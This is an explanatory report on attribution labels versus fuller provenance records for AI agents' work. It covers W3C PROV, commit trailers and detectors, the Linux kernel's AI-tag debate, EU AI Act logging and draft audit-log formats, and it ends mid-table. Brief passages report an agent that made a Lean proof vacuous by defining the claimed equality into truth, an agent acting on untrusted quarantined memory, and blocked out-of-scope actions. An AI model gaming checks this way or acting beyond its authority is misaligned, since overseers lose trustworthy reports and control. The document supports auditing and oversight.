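# Attribution and Provenance in Records of AI-Assisted Work

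## What is the difference between recording who acted and recording how and why?

An attribution record, such as a byline, names who or what took part in a piece of work, whether a person, an AI model or a tool. A provenance record is closer to a laboratory notebook. It describes how the result came about and why it took the form it did, so it covers the inputs, steps, rules in force, decisions and approvals.

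Both kinds of record existed before AI, but the difference between them matters more now because some AI systems carry out long series of steps by themselves. If nobody watched those steps, a reader can learn little about them from a name at the end.

### Agents and the records they leave

An agent is software that uses a language model to choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. The model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text and can only produce text itself. An ordinary program called the harness gives the model instructions and acts on its output. That output may include a tool call, which is a request to read a file, run a command or query a database. The harness runs the call, adds the result to the text and passes everything back to the model, which produces the next request. This repeats until the model returns a final answer or the harness stops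 the loop.

Nobody writes out the order of those steps in advance. An investigator can read a conventional program's source code and work out what it would have done with a given input, but can reconstruct an agent's sequence of steps only from whatever records someone kept.

Developers usually keep a trace, the step-by-step record of one run, and use it for debugging. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of the field, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say a trace includes instructions, retrieved documents, tool calls, tool outputs, memory operations and final responses. (They use "attribution" for the link between a claim and its supporting source, which is a separate subject.) An audit log may hold many of the same events, but an organisation keeps it so that someone else can later check what the agent did and whether the rules allowed it. A developer reading a trace knows the system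 and can often run it again, while an auditor may have neither advantage and may have reason to doubt whoever holds the log.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a company's nightly billing report has become slow, and an engineer asks a coding agent to speed it up. A company rule forbids changes to the database schema (the structure of its tables), including new indexes, which let a database find rows without scanning the whole table. The agent reads the customer table, then adds a cache to the report program so that it reuses stored balances instead of looking each one up again. The report runs faster, but a month later the cache is serving outdated balances, and customers who have paid still appear to owe money.

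The change carries one line about its origin, much like the labels that programmers attach to commits, the saved units of change in a code base:

`Generated with: coding agent`

The line is true. An engineer who has nothing else to go on, however, cannot find out:

- which rule applied to the work, and whether the agent had received it;
- what data the agent read before it wrote the cache;
- whether it considered another fix, such as an index or a better query;
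- who approved the change.

The answers would change what she does next. If the ban on indexes ruled out the obvious repair, the company may want to reconsider the ban. If the agent never received the rule, something else explains why it chose a cache, and the company has a second problem because the next agent may well create an index.

### The W3C PROV model

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has a general vocabulary for answering such questions. Its *PROV-DM* (2013) describes the past using three types of thing. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a dataset, a car or an idea. An activity occurs over a period of time and acts on entities. An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's actions. An agent in this sense can be a person, an organisation or running software, so the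 term is much broader than in "coding agent" and includes the engineer in the billing case.

Relations connect entities, activities and agents. An activity `used` an entity, and an entity `wasGeneratedBy` an activity. An activity `wasAssociatedWith` an agent that had a role in it. One activity `wasInformedBy` another when it used an entity that the other generated but the record doesn't name. In W3C's example, a driver pays a fine after a government agency enforces the traffic rules, and the unnamed entity may be the ticket.

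Had the company kept a fuller record of the billing change, it might have looked like this:

| PROV statement | In plain words |
|---|---|
| `used(read_table, customer_table)` | The reading step drew on the customer table. |
| `wasAssociatedWith(read_table, coding_agent)` | The coding agent did the reading. |
| `wasInformedBy(write_cache, read_table)` | The writing step used something that the reading step produced. |
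| `used(write_cache, schema_rule)` | The rule against schema changes was among the inputs to the writing step. |
| `wasAssociatedWith(write_cache, coding_agent)` | The coding agent did the writing. |
| `wasGeneratedBy(report_with_cache, write_cache)` | The writing step produced the new version of the report program. |
| `used(approve_change, report_with_cache)` | The approval step looked at that version. |
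| `wasAssociatedWith(approve_change, reviewer)` | A named reviewer gave the approval. |
| `actedOnBehalfOf(coding_agent, engineer)` | The coding agent worked for the engineer who set the task. |
| `wasAttributedTo(report_with_cache, coding_agent)` | The new version is the coding agent's work. |

Together the statements form a graph. By W3C's convention its arrows point from later things to earlier ones, so an investigator can start at the faulty program and walk back:

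```
report_with_cache --wasGeneratedBy--> write_cache
write_cache       --wasInformedBy---> read_table
read_table        --used------------> customer_table
```

Only the last row of the table is attribution. W3C defines it as a statement that some unspecified activity, associated with the agent, generated the entity, and recommends it for cases where the activity "is not known, or irrelevant". The label on the billing change gives only the information in that row. Provenance is the whole graph, including attribution, and nobody can reconstruct the other nine rows from the attribution alone.

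W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013), an introductory guide to the standard, shows why it helps to record how something was made as well as who made it. In its example, a blogger named Betty suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime figures. Using the record, she can trace the chart back to the step that drew it, then to the figures grouped by region, and finally to the government dataset and the list of regions behind them. The record also identifies Derek, who grouped the figures and drew the chart for a firm called Chart Generators Inc. From the attribution alone, Betty would know whom to contact but not where to find the mistake, because Derek's name would be on the chart whether the fault was in the data, the list of regions or the drawing.

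A graph of this kind can also look more informative than it is. W3C warns that use does not establish influence. For example, a painter may mix a colour that never reaches the canvas, and few people would say that the painting derives from it. Likewise, the row `used(write_cache, schema_rule)` records the rule as an input but does not show whether the rule affected the choice of a cache. Wang and colleagues therefore separate what the harness can log directly, such as the use and production of files, from dependence, which someone has to infer by replaying the run or changing one input and watching the result. They rank an agent's own statements about its run as the weakest evidence, since a stated reason may be false.

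### Why, where and why not

Database researchers had worked on a narrower form of the problem well before PROV. In *Why and Where*, Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001) distinguished two kinds of provenance for data returned by a database query. Why-provenance is the source data that influenced the existence of the result. Where-provenance is the location from which the query extracted the data.

Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, explain why-provenance and where-provenance with a travel portal. One table lists agencies and their phone numbers, another lists tours, and a query finds the name and number of every agency that offers a boat tour. BayTours, one of the agencies in the result, has one row in the agency table, t1, and two boat tours in the tour table, t5 and t6. Either tour is enough, so the why-provenance is {{t1, t5}, {t1, t6}}. Each inner set is a "witness",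 a set of rows sufficient to put BayTours in the result. The where-provenance of its phone number is a single cell, the phone column of t1.

How-provenance, a later notion, records the structure of a derivation as a polynomial. Cheney and colleagues give a second query, which counts an agency's home city as one of its destinations. One row of the result pairs San Francisco with the BayTours number, and its provenance is t1² + t1·t3, where t3 is a cable-car tour in the city. Multiplication represents rows that the query combined, and addition represents alternative ways of reaching the same output, so the row follows from t1 used twice or from t1 together with t3. Why-provenance reduces this to {{t1}, {t1, t3}}, which doesn't show that t1 was used twice.

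Their comparison also shows that two queries can return the same rows from every possible database and still differ in provenance, because provenance depends on how a query produces its result as well as on the result itself. If the boat-tour query takes the agency's name from the tour table instead of the agency table, the output stays the same but the where-provenance of the name changes. Two agent runs could likewise end in the same cache even though one read the rule and the customer table and the other read neither.

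All of this concerns results that exist, but *Why not?* (Chapman and Jagadish, 2009) examines why an expected result is missing. A customer of the travel portal might ask why a search for boat tours to Carmel returns nothing. The only Carmel tour in the table goes by train, so the query's transport condition excluded it. We can answer this question because the data and the query together determine what could have appeared. We can't explain in the same way why an agent didn't try a particular repair on a slow report, because no table lists the repairs it might have tried.

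PROV gives little help with this, since its relations describe what happened. Aryan and Ekaputra (2026), in *Semantic Provenance and Policy-Aware Explanations for Agentic Coding Systems*, record a coding agent's runs in PROV terms and add fields for a refusal's status, reason and policy identifier. In their sample trace, the agent attempts a shell command, which the system blocks under a policy against network commands. A "why-not" query returns each blocked action with its recorded reason. A query like this would find the billing agent's attempt to create an index if the system had refused it, but would return nothing if the agent had passed over the index without trying to create it.

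Aryan and Ekaputra's prototype also shows how easily a graph can overstate what its makers know. They use `wasInformedBy` to link every action to the one immediately before it, and call the result a causal chain. W3C's definition is stricter, requiring the later activity to have used something from the earlier one. Wang and colleagues don't treat succession as a relation at all, which seems right, because a blocked network command that follows a test run may have nothing to do with the tests. The prototype's evaluation is also small, covering fifteen runs of one bug-fixing task. Median query times were between about 13 and 31 milliseconds, but Aryan and Ekaputra leave for later work whether the queries reconstruct a run accurately or help a developer.

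### Decision provenance, and what each record is good for

Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018), in *Decision Provenance*, applied the idea to decisions instead of data. They were concerned with connected systems run by several organisations, where a reading from one faulty sensor can cause problems far away that are hard to trace back. Decision provenance exposes "decision pipelines", which consist of the inputs to a decision, its nature, and its effects, whether people made the decision while designing the system or the system made it while running. The main addition is tracing forward to a decision's effects. In the billing case, tracing backward leads from a stale balance to the cache and then to the rule and the table, while tracing forward leads from the cache to every report that carried a wrong balance. The company needs to find those reports before it can correct anyone's bill.

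*Towards an accountable Internet of Things* (2021) restates the proposal and includes system configuration, business processes and workflow state in the context worth recording. For a cache, configuration alone could explain why a stored balance was still in use, since one setting often determines how long it is kept. In both works, decision provenance is still a proposal, supported by arguments from law and system design.

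Attribution labels take little effort and are enough for some purposes. A reader who wants to know whether AI was used in an article doesn't need a record of the steps, and neither does a contributor who wants credit. Labels also let a team that has lost confidence in a particular model find the work it contributed to, as long as that work has labels that name the model.

Diagnosing a failure requires the provenance graph, not just the name of the system involved. Singh and colleagues describe a bad outcome that might stem from a sensor sending invalid readings, a designer's poor selection of data, or a model applied where it did not belong. Each cause needs a different repair, but a record that names only the system would be the same in all three cases.

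Accountability also requires the graph. W3C allows software to count as an agent with "some form of responsibility". Singh and colleagues take accountability to mean settling who is responsible for an occurrence and who owes an explanation for it, and the parties who can owe one are generally people and organisations, who answer for the machines under their control. A label that names only the coding agent therefore does not identify anyone who could be held to account. The record also needs the responsibility chain, the sequence of people and systems through which authority for the action passed. PROV can express this chain with `actedOnBehalfOf`, but W3C deliberately leaves open who in it bears responsibility and to what degree. A good record could establish that the reviewer approved the cache after seeing only a test of its speed, but the company would have to judge whether she should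 have asked about stale balances.

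## How reliably do current labels show which work an AI did?

A label that names an AI tool is usually correct, but a missing label is poor evidence that people did the work alone. In one large project whose code came entirely from agents, fewer than three in ten commits carried any sign of an agent. Most of the evidence comes from software development, where version control keeps a dated history of every change.

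### Where programmers put the labels

Git, the most widely used version-control program, stores a message with each commit. Programmers can end the message with trailers, which are lines consisting of a name and a value:

```
Co-authored-by: Claude <noreply@anthropic.com>
Assisted-by: LLM coccinelle sparse
```

The code-hosting site GitHub introduced `Co-authored-by` to credit a second person, and coding agents now use it too. The Apache Software Foundation's *"Authored by" and "Co-authored" tags*, an unofficial draft, treats whoever made the substantive creative choices as the author, even if an AI tool drafted parts of the code. It lets projects list the tool as a co-author for the record, without implying legal authorship. `Assisted-by` avoids the question of whether the tool is an author. In the example above, `coccinelle` and `sparse` are code-analysis programs that the contributor also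 used.

Some agents commit from their own accounts, such as `cursoragent` or `google-labs-jules[bot]`. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of 7.8 million commits, used such accounts to identify four agents and the `Co-Authored-By: Claude` trailer to identify a fifth, Claude Code. Accounts and trailers both apply to a whole commit, so neither shows which lines the agent wrote.

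### Agent Trace, field by field

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), which the maker of the Cursor code editor published in January as a draft for comment, is a format for recording AI contributions line by line. Each record has these fields:

| Field | Required? | Content |
|---|---|---|
| `version`, `id`, `timestamp` | Yes | The version of the format, a unique identifier and the time of recording |
| `vcs` | No | The version-control system and the revision that the record describes |
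| `tool` | No | The name and version of the tool that made the record |
| `files` | Yes | The path of each file, with the conversations that contributed to it |
| `url` | No | A link to the conversation that produced the code |
| `contributor` | No | A type (`human`, `ai`, `mixed` or `unknown`) and, optionally, a model identifier |
| `ranges` | Yes | The first and last line of each passage from that conversation |
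| `content_hash` | No | A fingerprint of the passage, so that a tool can find it after it moves |
| `related` | No | Links to other material, such as the session or the prompt |
| `metadata` | No | Anything else the vendor wants to add |

To find the origin of a line, a developer uses Git to identify the revision that last changed it, opens the record for that revision and looks for the range containing the line. This method can fail when programmers merge branches or rewrite a project's history, and Cursor leaves implementers to handle both cases. The draft's own examples would fail validation because they use the version number 0.1.0, while its schema accepts only two-part numbers such as 1.0.

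Because `contributor` is optional, a record can list a range of lines without showing who or what wrote them. The value `mixed` covers both a person's edits to AI output and an AI's edits to a person's code, though a reviewer might treat the two differently.

Agent Trace has no field for the constraints on the agent, the data it read or the alternatives it considered. The linked conversation may contain some of this, but the link is optional, and Cursor doesn't specify what the conversation must include or how long anyone must keep it. A vendor could put the missing information in `metadata`, but other tools would not be able to interpret it.

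### How much work goes unlabelled

Researchers can count missing labels only if they have another way of knowing who did the work. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually clear case, in which AI agents translated a long proof from quantum complexity theory into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The agents generated all 126,367 lines of Lean, but only 788 of the project's 2,778 commits (28.4%) carried an agent marker. Of these, 464 came from agent accounts and 324 had trailers. In early sessions the agents used the Git identity already set up on the host machine, so their commits looked like a person's.

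This is a single project, so its percentage can't be assumed to hold for others. But it shows that counting markers can miss most of an agent's work.

*Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes a similar gap at a company where 293 of 1,019 commits (29%) had an AI trailer. Only two of the five developers used the trailer, so the paper treats the figure as an understatement. Counting commits also ignores how large each one is. An agent on another platform had built the first version of the software, and the company imported about 241,000 lines of it in a single commit.

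AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests (proposed changes that a project reviews before accepting them), has errors of the same kind. Horikawa and colleagues cite an earlier study that found explicit agent identifiers in 5.0% of 6,618 pull requests labelled as human, or about 330. The study could not detect agent-written pull requests that lacked an identifier, so the true number may be higher.

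*The AI Attribution Paradox* (Kraishan, 2025) examined 14,300 commits and found that 29.5% explicitly credited an AI tool. We can't use this to estimate how often developers disclose AI use, because Kraishan found the commits by searching their messages for the names of AI tools and phrases such as "ai generated". A developer who used AI without mentioning it was unlikely to be in the sample. The study's figure of 95.2% for AI use also mainly reflects how the commits were selected.

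In Kraishan's sample, explicit credit appeared in 80.5% of the commits involving Claude but only 9.0% of those involving GitHub Copilot. Kraishan interprets disclosure as a way for developers to manage their reputations, but the tools' default settings may explain much of the gap. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of the instruction files that projects write for agents, notes that tools differ in whether they add a trailer by default. Among projects in the census with any AI-marked commit in their latest 100, 88.0% had a Claude marker. A chart of marked commits therefore mostly shows the use of Claude.

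### Settings and false labels

Users can change or disable many of these labels. Horikawa and colleagues note that Claude Code lets users replace its attribution with any text, and that Cursor lets users and administrators turn off its trailer.

Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, has a setting called `git.addAICoAuthor` that controls when it adds a line to a commit crediting Copilot as co-author. The `off` option never adds the line, `chatAndAgent` adds it for code from the chat feature, and `all` adds it for any AI-generated code, including completions. In April 2026, Microsoft changed the default from `off` to `all` in version 1.117. A bug then caused the editor to credit Copilot for completions that came from elsewhere, even for users who had disabled the editor's AI features.

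heise online, in *WTF: Microsoft forces "Co-Authored-by Copilot" in commits*, found `chatAndAgent` as the default in version 1.118. According to It's FOSS, the developer who had approved the original change apologised for enabling the feature without enough scrutiny, and a fix returned the default to `off` and corrected the detection error. Someone who worked in the same way throughout could thus have left a different record under each release. A researcher counting Copilot trailers might see a rise and fall in AI use that never happened.

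False labels can also hurt the people they describe. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* quotes a user who worried about appearing to use an AI tool that the company had not approved.

When an agent's name does appear, it is usually correct. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) reports a manual check of 500 commits that its search had classified as agents' work, and all 500 classifications were correct. But this kind of check depends on what the commit shows, so a false Copilot trailer would probably have passed because it would have looked the same as a true one.

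### Reluctance to disclose, and the Linux kernel's rule

People may not add a label even when it is required. In IBM Research's *AI is changing how we work*, the researcher Justin Weisz says that IBM developers were supposed to tag code written with the company's assistant but were reluctant to. Some thought they would be embarrassed if their colleagues knew. In a separate IBM survey, 155 workers generally gave a person more credit than an AI for equivalent work, so a developer who discloses AI help may have some reason to expect less credit.

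Disclosing AI use may draw a milder reaction than people fear. Kraishan found that commits with explicit attribution drew 23% more questions and 21% more comments, but no more hostility. However, those commits came from developers who were willing to mention AI, and others may have stayed silent because they expected a worse reception.

Linux kernel developers spent much of 2026 arguing about a compulsory label. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* called for an `Assisted-by` trailer with the agent's name, the model version and any specialised analysis tools. Only a person could add `Signed-off-by`, the line in which a contributor certifies the right to submit the code, and that person took full responsibility for the contribution.

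On 1 July Christian Brauner, a kernel developer, proposed replacing the agent and model names with `LLM`, for large language model. Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*, complained on the developers' mailing list that the project's history had become free advertising for AI companies. He added that most people outside the core group didn't disclose their use of AI anyway, and that he would rather have no requirement at all.

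Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled that the rule asked for names so that developers could find a particular model's commits. They might need to do so if a copyright ruling went against the model or if it turned out to favour a particular type of security flaw (Corbet (2026), in *Re: [PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*). The generic label supports neither use, though Corbet would not predict whether either would ever matter.

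Jeff Layton went further than Brauner and proposed removing the requirement. In an exchange with Layton, Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior developer, said he wanted people to follow the rule but did not care about the model's name (Layton (2026), in *Re: [PATCH] Documentation*). He only wanted to know whether someone had used a language model, so he could take it into account in his review. Theodore Ts'o, whom Chehab (2026) quotes in the same thread, pointed out that some developers might be using unreleased models whose names were not public.

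Others wanted the label to describe what the model had done. Laurent Pinchart, quoted by Stoakes (2026) in that thread, preferred a form such as `Assisted-by: LLM # generate some test cases`. On 22 July Corbet resent Brauner's patch and mentioned that at least one maintainer was deleting the tags before applying patches (Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*). Konstantin Ryabitsev (2026) replied that it was easy to teach an agent to list what it was used for, as in `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`, though he did not ask for the list to be included in that version of the rule.

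As a compromise, the development version of the Linux kernel documentation adopted `LLM` without the list of uses. According to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026), senior maintainers soon agreed to deprecate the tag at a meeting in Prague on 8 October, and Sasha Levin posted a patch the next day to remove it from the documentation. Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) described the removal as almost certain, while IlSoftware.it's *Linux, cambia la regola sull'AI* cautioned that no final decision had been made.

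Poor compliance was the main reason. Linux Stans cites a count by the Linux news site LWN, which found the tag on 1,884 of 18,533 changes (about 10%) in the development of version 7.3. Dave Airlie, who maintains the kernel's graphics code, guessed that about 90% of contributors were using language models. These figures can't be combined into a rate of non-disclosure, since one counts changes and the other is a guess about people. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others knew about it but didn't disclose their AI use, partly because they feared a backlash.

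The maintainers still wanted to know how contributors made their patches, and suggested that they explain this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a series of patches. A poster in the Fedora forum thread *Bad example?* says that Kubernetes, another large open-source project, bans such trailers over marketing concerns and asks for disclosure in the pull request instead. Either method may give reviewers more detail, but the information normally stays out of the commit message, so a later search of the code's history would not find it.

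### Mixed work, and attempts to detect it

A label can also become less accurate as people edit the code. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study in which 45.1% of merged pull requests from Claude Code were changed further. Projects often combine all the commits in a pull request into one, which can put a person's work and an agent's work under a single label.

Without a label, reviewers have to judge by appearance. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request that added 8,770 lines to a media player. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, while the contributor said that AI had provided only autocompletion. The commits had no agent signature, and the available evidence could not establish who was right.

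Horikawa and colleagues tested whether software could do better. They collected commits from 1,226 projects, removed the trailers and other signatures, and trained detectors to tell agents' commits from people's. The best detector on the full test set had an AUC of 0.859, meaning that it would rank a randomly chosen agent commit above a randomly chosen human one about 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

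That sounds accurate, but only 5.9% of the commits were labelled as agents' work. At the chosen threshold, the detector found 49.7% of them, and 33.2% of the commits it flagged were correct. In a typical batch of 100,000 commits, this would mean:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Agent commits (5,900) | about 2,900 | about 3,000 |
| Human commits (94,100) | about 5,900 | about 88,200 |

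About two thirds of the people whose commits the detector flagged would therefore be wrongly suspected, if the labels behind the test are right. But the study labelled a commit "human" if it had no recognised AI signature, so some of the apparent false alarms could be undisclosed agent work. Horikawa and colleagues also warn that detecting labelled commits after removing their signatures is a different test from detecting commits whose authors chose not to disclose AI use.

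The detectors relied mainly on the length of the commit message and the size of the change. In the median project, a typical Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for a person's. When the researchers compared commits of similar size, one detector's AUC for Claude Code fell from 0.786 to 0.543, barely better than chance. Agents could escape detection by writing shorter messages, and people's messages are getting longer.

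Detectors did worse on agents they hadn't been trained on. One trained without any Claude Code commits found only 0.5% of 141,034 such commits at its chosen threshold. GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model that received 16 labelled examples but no special training, did about as well as the purpose-built detectors on a smaller sample. Horikawa and colleagues conclude that detection can help maintainers decide what to review first but can't replace a record made at the time. They recommend signed metadata that survives later edits over an optional line in a commit message.

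### What an accurate label would leave unanswered

Some proposals would record more than a name. Spinellis (*Documenting AI-generated code commits*, 2026) suggests recording the tool, the model, a summary of the task, the prompts, the number of tokens (units of text) processed and the AI's role, such as design or bug-fixing. This would preserve instructions that a developer typed into a prompt, but the proposal has no dedicated place for standing rules, the files the agent read or the approaches it rejected. Spinellis also expects that people will often leave out the AI's responses and reasoning.

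If all 2,778 commits in the mathematical project had been labeled correctly, the labels would have named an agent on both sound and faulty work. Lu and colleagues describe a case in which the original paper claims that a sum over the edges of a graph equals a matrix formula. In an early draft, an agent defined the sum as the matrix formula, so the equality was true by definition and the agent had proved nothing about the sum in the paper. Lean accepted the draft because its logic was valid.

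Reviewers had to compare the definition with the paper to find the problem. A later repair proved the equality from the original sum. When the paper appeared to be wrong, the team wrote a note describing the paper's claim, the obstacle, a proposed correction and the effect on later results. Human supervisors then decided whether to correct the paper or repair the formal proof.

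## What do existing laws and standards require a log to contain?

The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, but for most of these systems it doesn't list what the log must contain. Its logging articles don't mention the constraints on a system, the alternatives it rejected or its reasons. Some technical formats for agents' logs have fields for this information. Most of those fields are optional, and the formats are drafts or voluntary conventions.

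### The EU AI Act

The Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists uses that make a system high-risk, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. A system also counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift or medical device, that already needs an outside assessment. An agent that speeds up a billing report would normally be in neither group.

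Article 12 concerns the design of the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, an official online copy of the text, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification;
- monitoring the system after it goes on the market;
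- monitoring its operation by the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

This is a list of purposes, and the provider (the company that develops or markets the system) has to work out which events to log for them. *Record keeping*, an engineering guide to the Act, advises basing the choice on a risk assessment and the system's intended purpose.

The article sets a specific minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a watch list. Logs from these systems must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. An investigator could learn from such a log who confirmed a false match, but not why.

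Article 19, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. If an agent runs on a vendor's servers, the vendor and its customer may therefore each hold part of the record of a single run.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues for a broader reading of the law, under which a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is not enough to comply when people and AI share the work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. It proposes also recording transfers of authority, oversight checkpoints, attempts to repair mistakes and who owned the final decision. One of its examples is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for wrong information from its chatbot.

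Article 12 allows this reading, because an unnoticed handover could plausibly count as a situation that creates risk. But it expressly requires the names of human verifiers only for remote biometric identification, which suggests that its drafters did not expect every high-risk log to include them. A provider that logged only system events could reasonably argue that it had complied.

### When the logging duties begin

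None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the parts of the Act that contain the three articles. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The regulation cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up the national bodies that will oversee compliance.

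The Act will cover a high-risk system already in use on the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so many older systems may never come under the rules. For example, a recruitment agent that enters service in November 2027 could run for years without a legal duty to log. Vendors often replace the underlying model, so how many systems stay exempt may depend largely on whether that counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

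The Omnibus also provides for Commission guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15 and Article 26, which could give providers more detail about the contents of a log. The Omnibus includes "Agentic AI" in a list of codes describing which technologies an assessment body is qualified to examine, but this code does not add to the logging requirements.

### ISO, NIST and the Singapore Consensus

International standards may eventually specify some of the details. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a joint project on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970. Its scope includes an information model for logged events, to be used alongside a risk-management system. ISO and IEC standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

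In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on the identity and authorisation of AI agents. NIST invited comments on how agents should log their actions and how organisations could link those actions to a person's authorisation. The paper is a step towards guidance and is not binding.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) followed a meeting in May and drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The second is traceable identity and the third is auditability, so an organisation that can name the agent behind an action would still need to meet the auditability principle. Legibility is another separate principle.

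The consensus has no legal force and describes its focus as research priorities, not policy. Bengio and colleagues caution that the evidence and practices behind its ten principles vary considerably in maturity. They find that responsibility is spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects. The company answerable for an agent may therefore depend on logs that another company creates.

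### Agent Audit Trail

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes the most detailed set of fields for an agent's audit log, but the format is still very provisional. Sharif submitted it as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Individuals can submit such drafts, and each lapses after six months unless its author replaces it. The second version, dated 19 August 2026, expires in February 2027. The draft is labelled "Standards Track" because Sharif hopes it will become a standard.

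Every record must have twelve fields:

| Purpose | Mandatory fields |
|---|---|
| Identify the record and its time | `record_id`, `timestamp` |
| Identify the agent and the run | `agent_id`, `agent_version`, `session_id` |
| Describe the action | `action_type`, `action_detail`, `outcome` |
| Show how far others have verified the agent's identity | `trust_level` |
| Link the record to the one before | `parent_record_id`, `prev_hash` |
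| Show whether the record came before, during or after the action | `record_phase` |

The name of the language model is optional, although it is the main thing that many of the labels on commits provide.

Sharif added the last field in August. Under the first version, from March, an agent's operator could write every record after the event and still conform, without showing that a policy check had stopped anything. The new version requires the record of a denied decision to exist before the action would have run. For high-risk systems, it also requires a record before any change to an outside system, such as a database write.

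The only mandatory detail about an agent's decision is its type. In Sharif's example, a payment agent approves a £500 transfer, and the record also includes the identifier of a payment policy, a confidence score of 0.97, the number of alternatives considered (two) and a fingerprint of the agent's reasoning.

An investigator can see which policy supposedly governed the payment, and could look it up if the company kept that version. The agent considered two alternatives, but the log doesn't identify them. The alternatives might have been to reject the payment and to ask a person, or they might have been two ways of sending the money.

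The reasoning appears only as a hash, a short code computed from the text. Anyone who has the original text can recompute the hash and check that it matches, but nobody can recover the text from the hash. To protect privacy, Sharif also hashes the data that an agent sends to a tool and receives from it, and prohibits the raw data in the log. A company may keep the originals in a separate system, linked by the record's identifier. If it doesn't, the log can show that the agent queried a database, but not what the query was or what came back.

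When an agent escalates a matter to a person or to a system with more authority, the draft also requires the record to include the reason as text. A short code such as `confidence_below_threshold` is enough.

Sharif presents the format as a way to comply with the AI Act, but the draft misdescribes the law. It still gives August 2026 as the starting date, and it applies the minimum logging list for remote biometric identification to every high-risk system. Its proposed fields also match that list poorly. For the reference database, Sharif offers the agent and model identifiers, but an investigator couldn't use either to determine which watch list the system had searched. For the input data behind a match, Sharif offers a hash, which would help only if the company had kept the image elsewhere. Companies would need to check the draft's compliance checklist against the Act before relying on it.

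### The SCITT drafts

Other drafts build on the work of Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT), an IETF group that is designing public or shared registers for signed statements. One defines an Agent Action Capsule, a signed record of what happened when an agent tried to act. The system produces a capsule even if it blocks the action or the action times out, so the log doesn't contain only successes.

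*Binding Per-Action Authorization and Memory Provenance into Agent Action Capsules* (Rampalli, 2026) argues that a record needs to show what the agent did, whether it had permission, and why it believed it should act, but that the capsule records only the first. Rampalli's optional extension requires a reference to the authorisation. It can also include a fingerprint of the agent's stored memory and a claim that the agent did not rely on quarantined entries, meaning stored content that the system had set aside because it did not come from the user.

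The difference matters when an agent properly carries out a permitted action for a bad reason. Suppose an agent has permission to make a payment and does so because of a quarantined message from a tool. A capsule alone would show a successful payment. With the extension, an auditor with access to the memory records could find that the belief behind the payment came from an untrusted source.

The extension can also carry a code for why the control system blocked an action, such as `ScopeCreep` for an action beyond the agent's authority, but it has no field for the agent's own reasons. Rampalli warns that a reference to an authorisation proves nothing until someone follows it and checks that it covers the action. Like Sharif's, this draft is one person's proposal. It expires on 6 January 2027, and Rampalli seeks only "informational" status for it.

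### OpenTelemetry and PROV-AGENT

Engineers are more likely to come across OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common conventions for monitoring software. It represents a run as a trace made of spans, each covering one timed operation, such as a call to a model or a tool. Its conventions for generative AI standardize the names that different vendors use for details such as the model, the agent and the number of tokens.

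Under the 2025 conventions, monitoring tools were not supposed to record the text of prompts, system instructions or model outputs unless the user opted in. This default avoids filling monitoring systems with personal data and very long texts. But an agent's rules are often in its system instructions, so a developer who accepts the default may have no record of what the agent was told, though the log shows precisely how long each step took.

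PROV-AGENT, which Souza and colleagues published in 2025, starts from provenance instead of monitoring. It extends the W3C's PROV vocabulary to prompts, model calls and responses, so that a graph can connect a model's response to its input data and to the later steps that used it. Wang and colleagues cite it as an example of recording how one piece of content derives from another, but caution that a record of derivation doesn't establish that the transformation was correct.

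### The instruments compared

The table shows whether each instrument has a place to record each of the five things an investigator might need. "Required" means a log must include the information to conform. In Rampalli's case, "required" applies only to capsules that use the extension. PROV-AGENT is a vocabulary, so it doesn't require anyone to record a particular item.

| Instrument | Identity | Constraints | Data access | Alternatives | Stated reasons |
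|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, most high-risk systems | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| AI Act, remote biometric identification | Required (people who verify results) | Absent | Required (database and matching input) | Absent | Absent |
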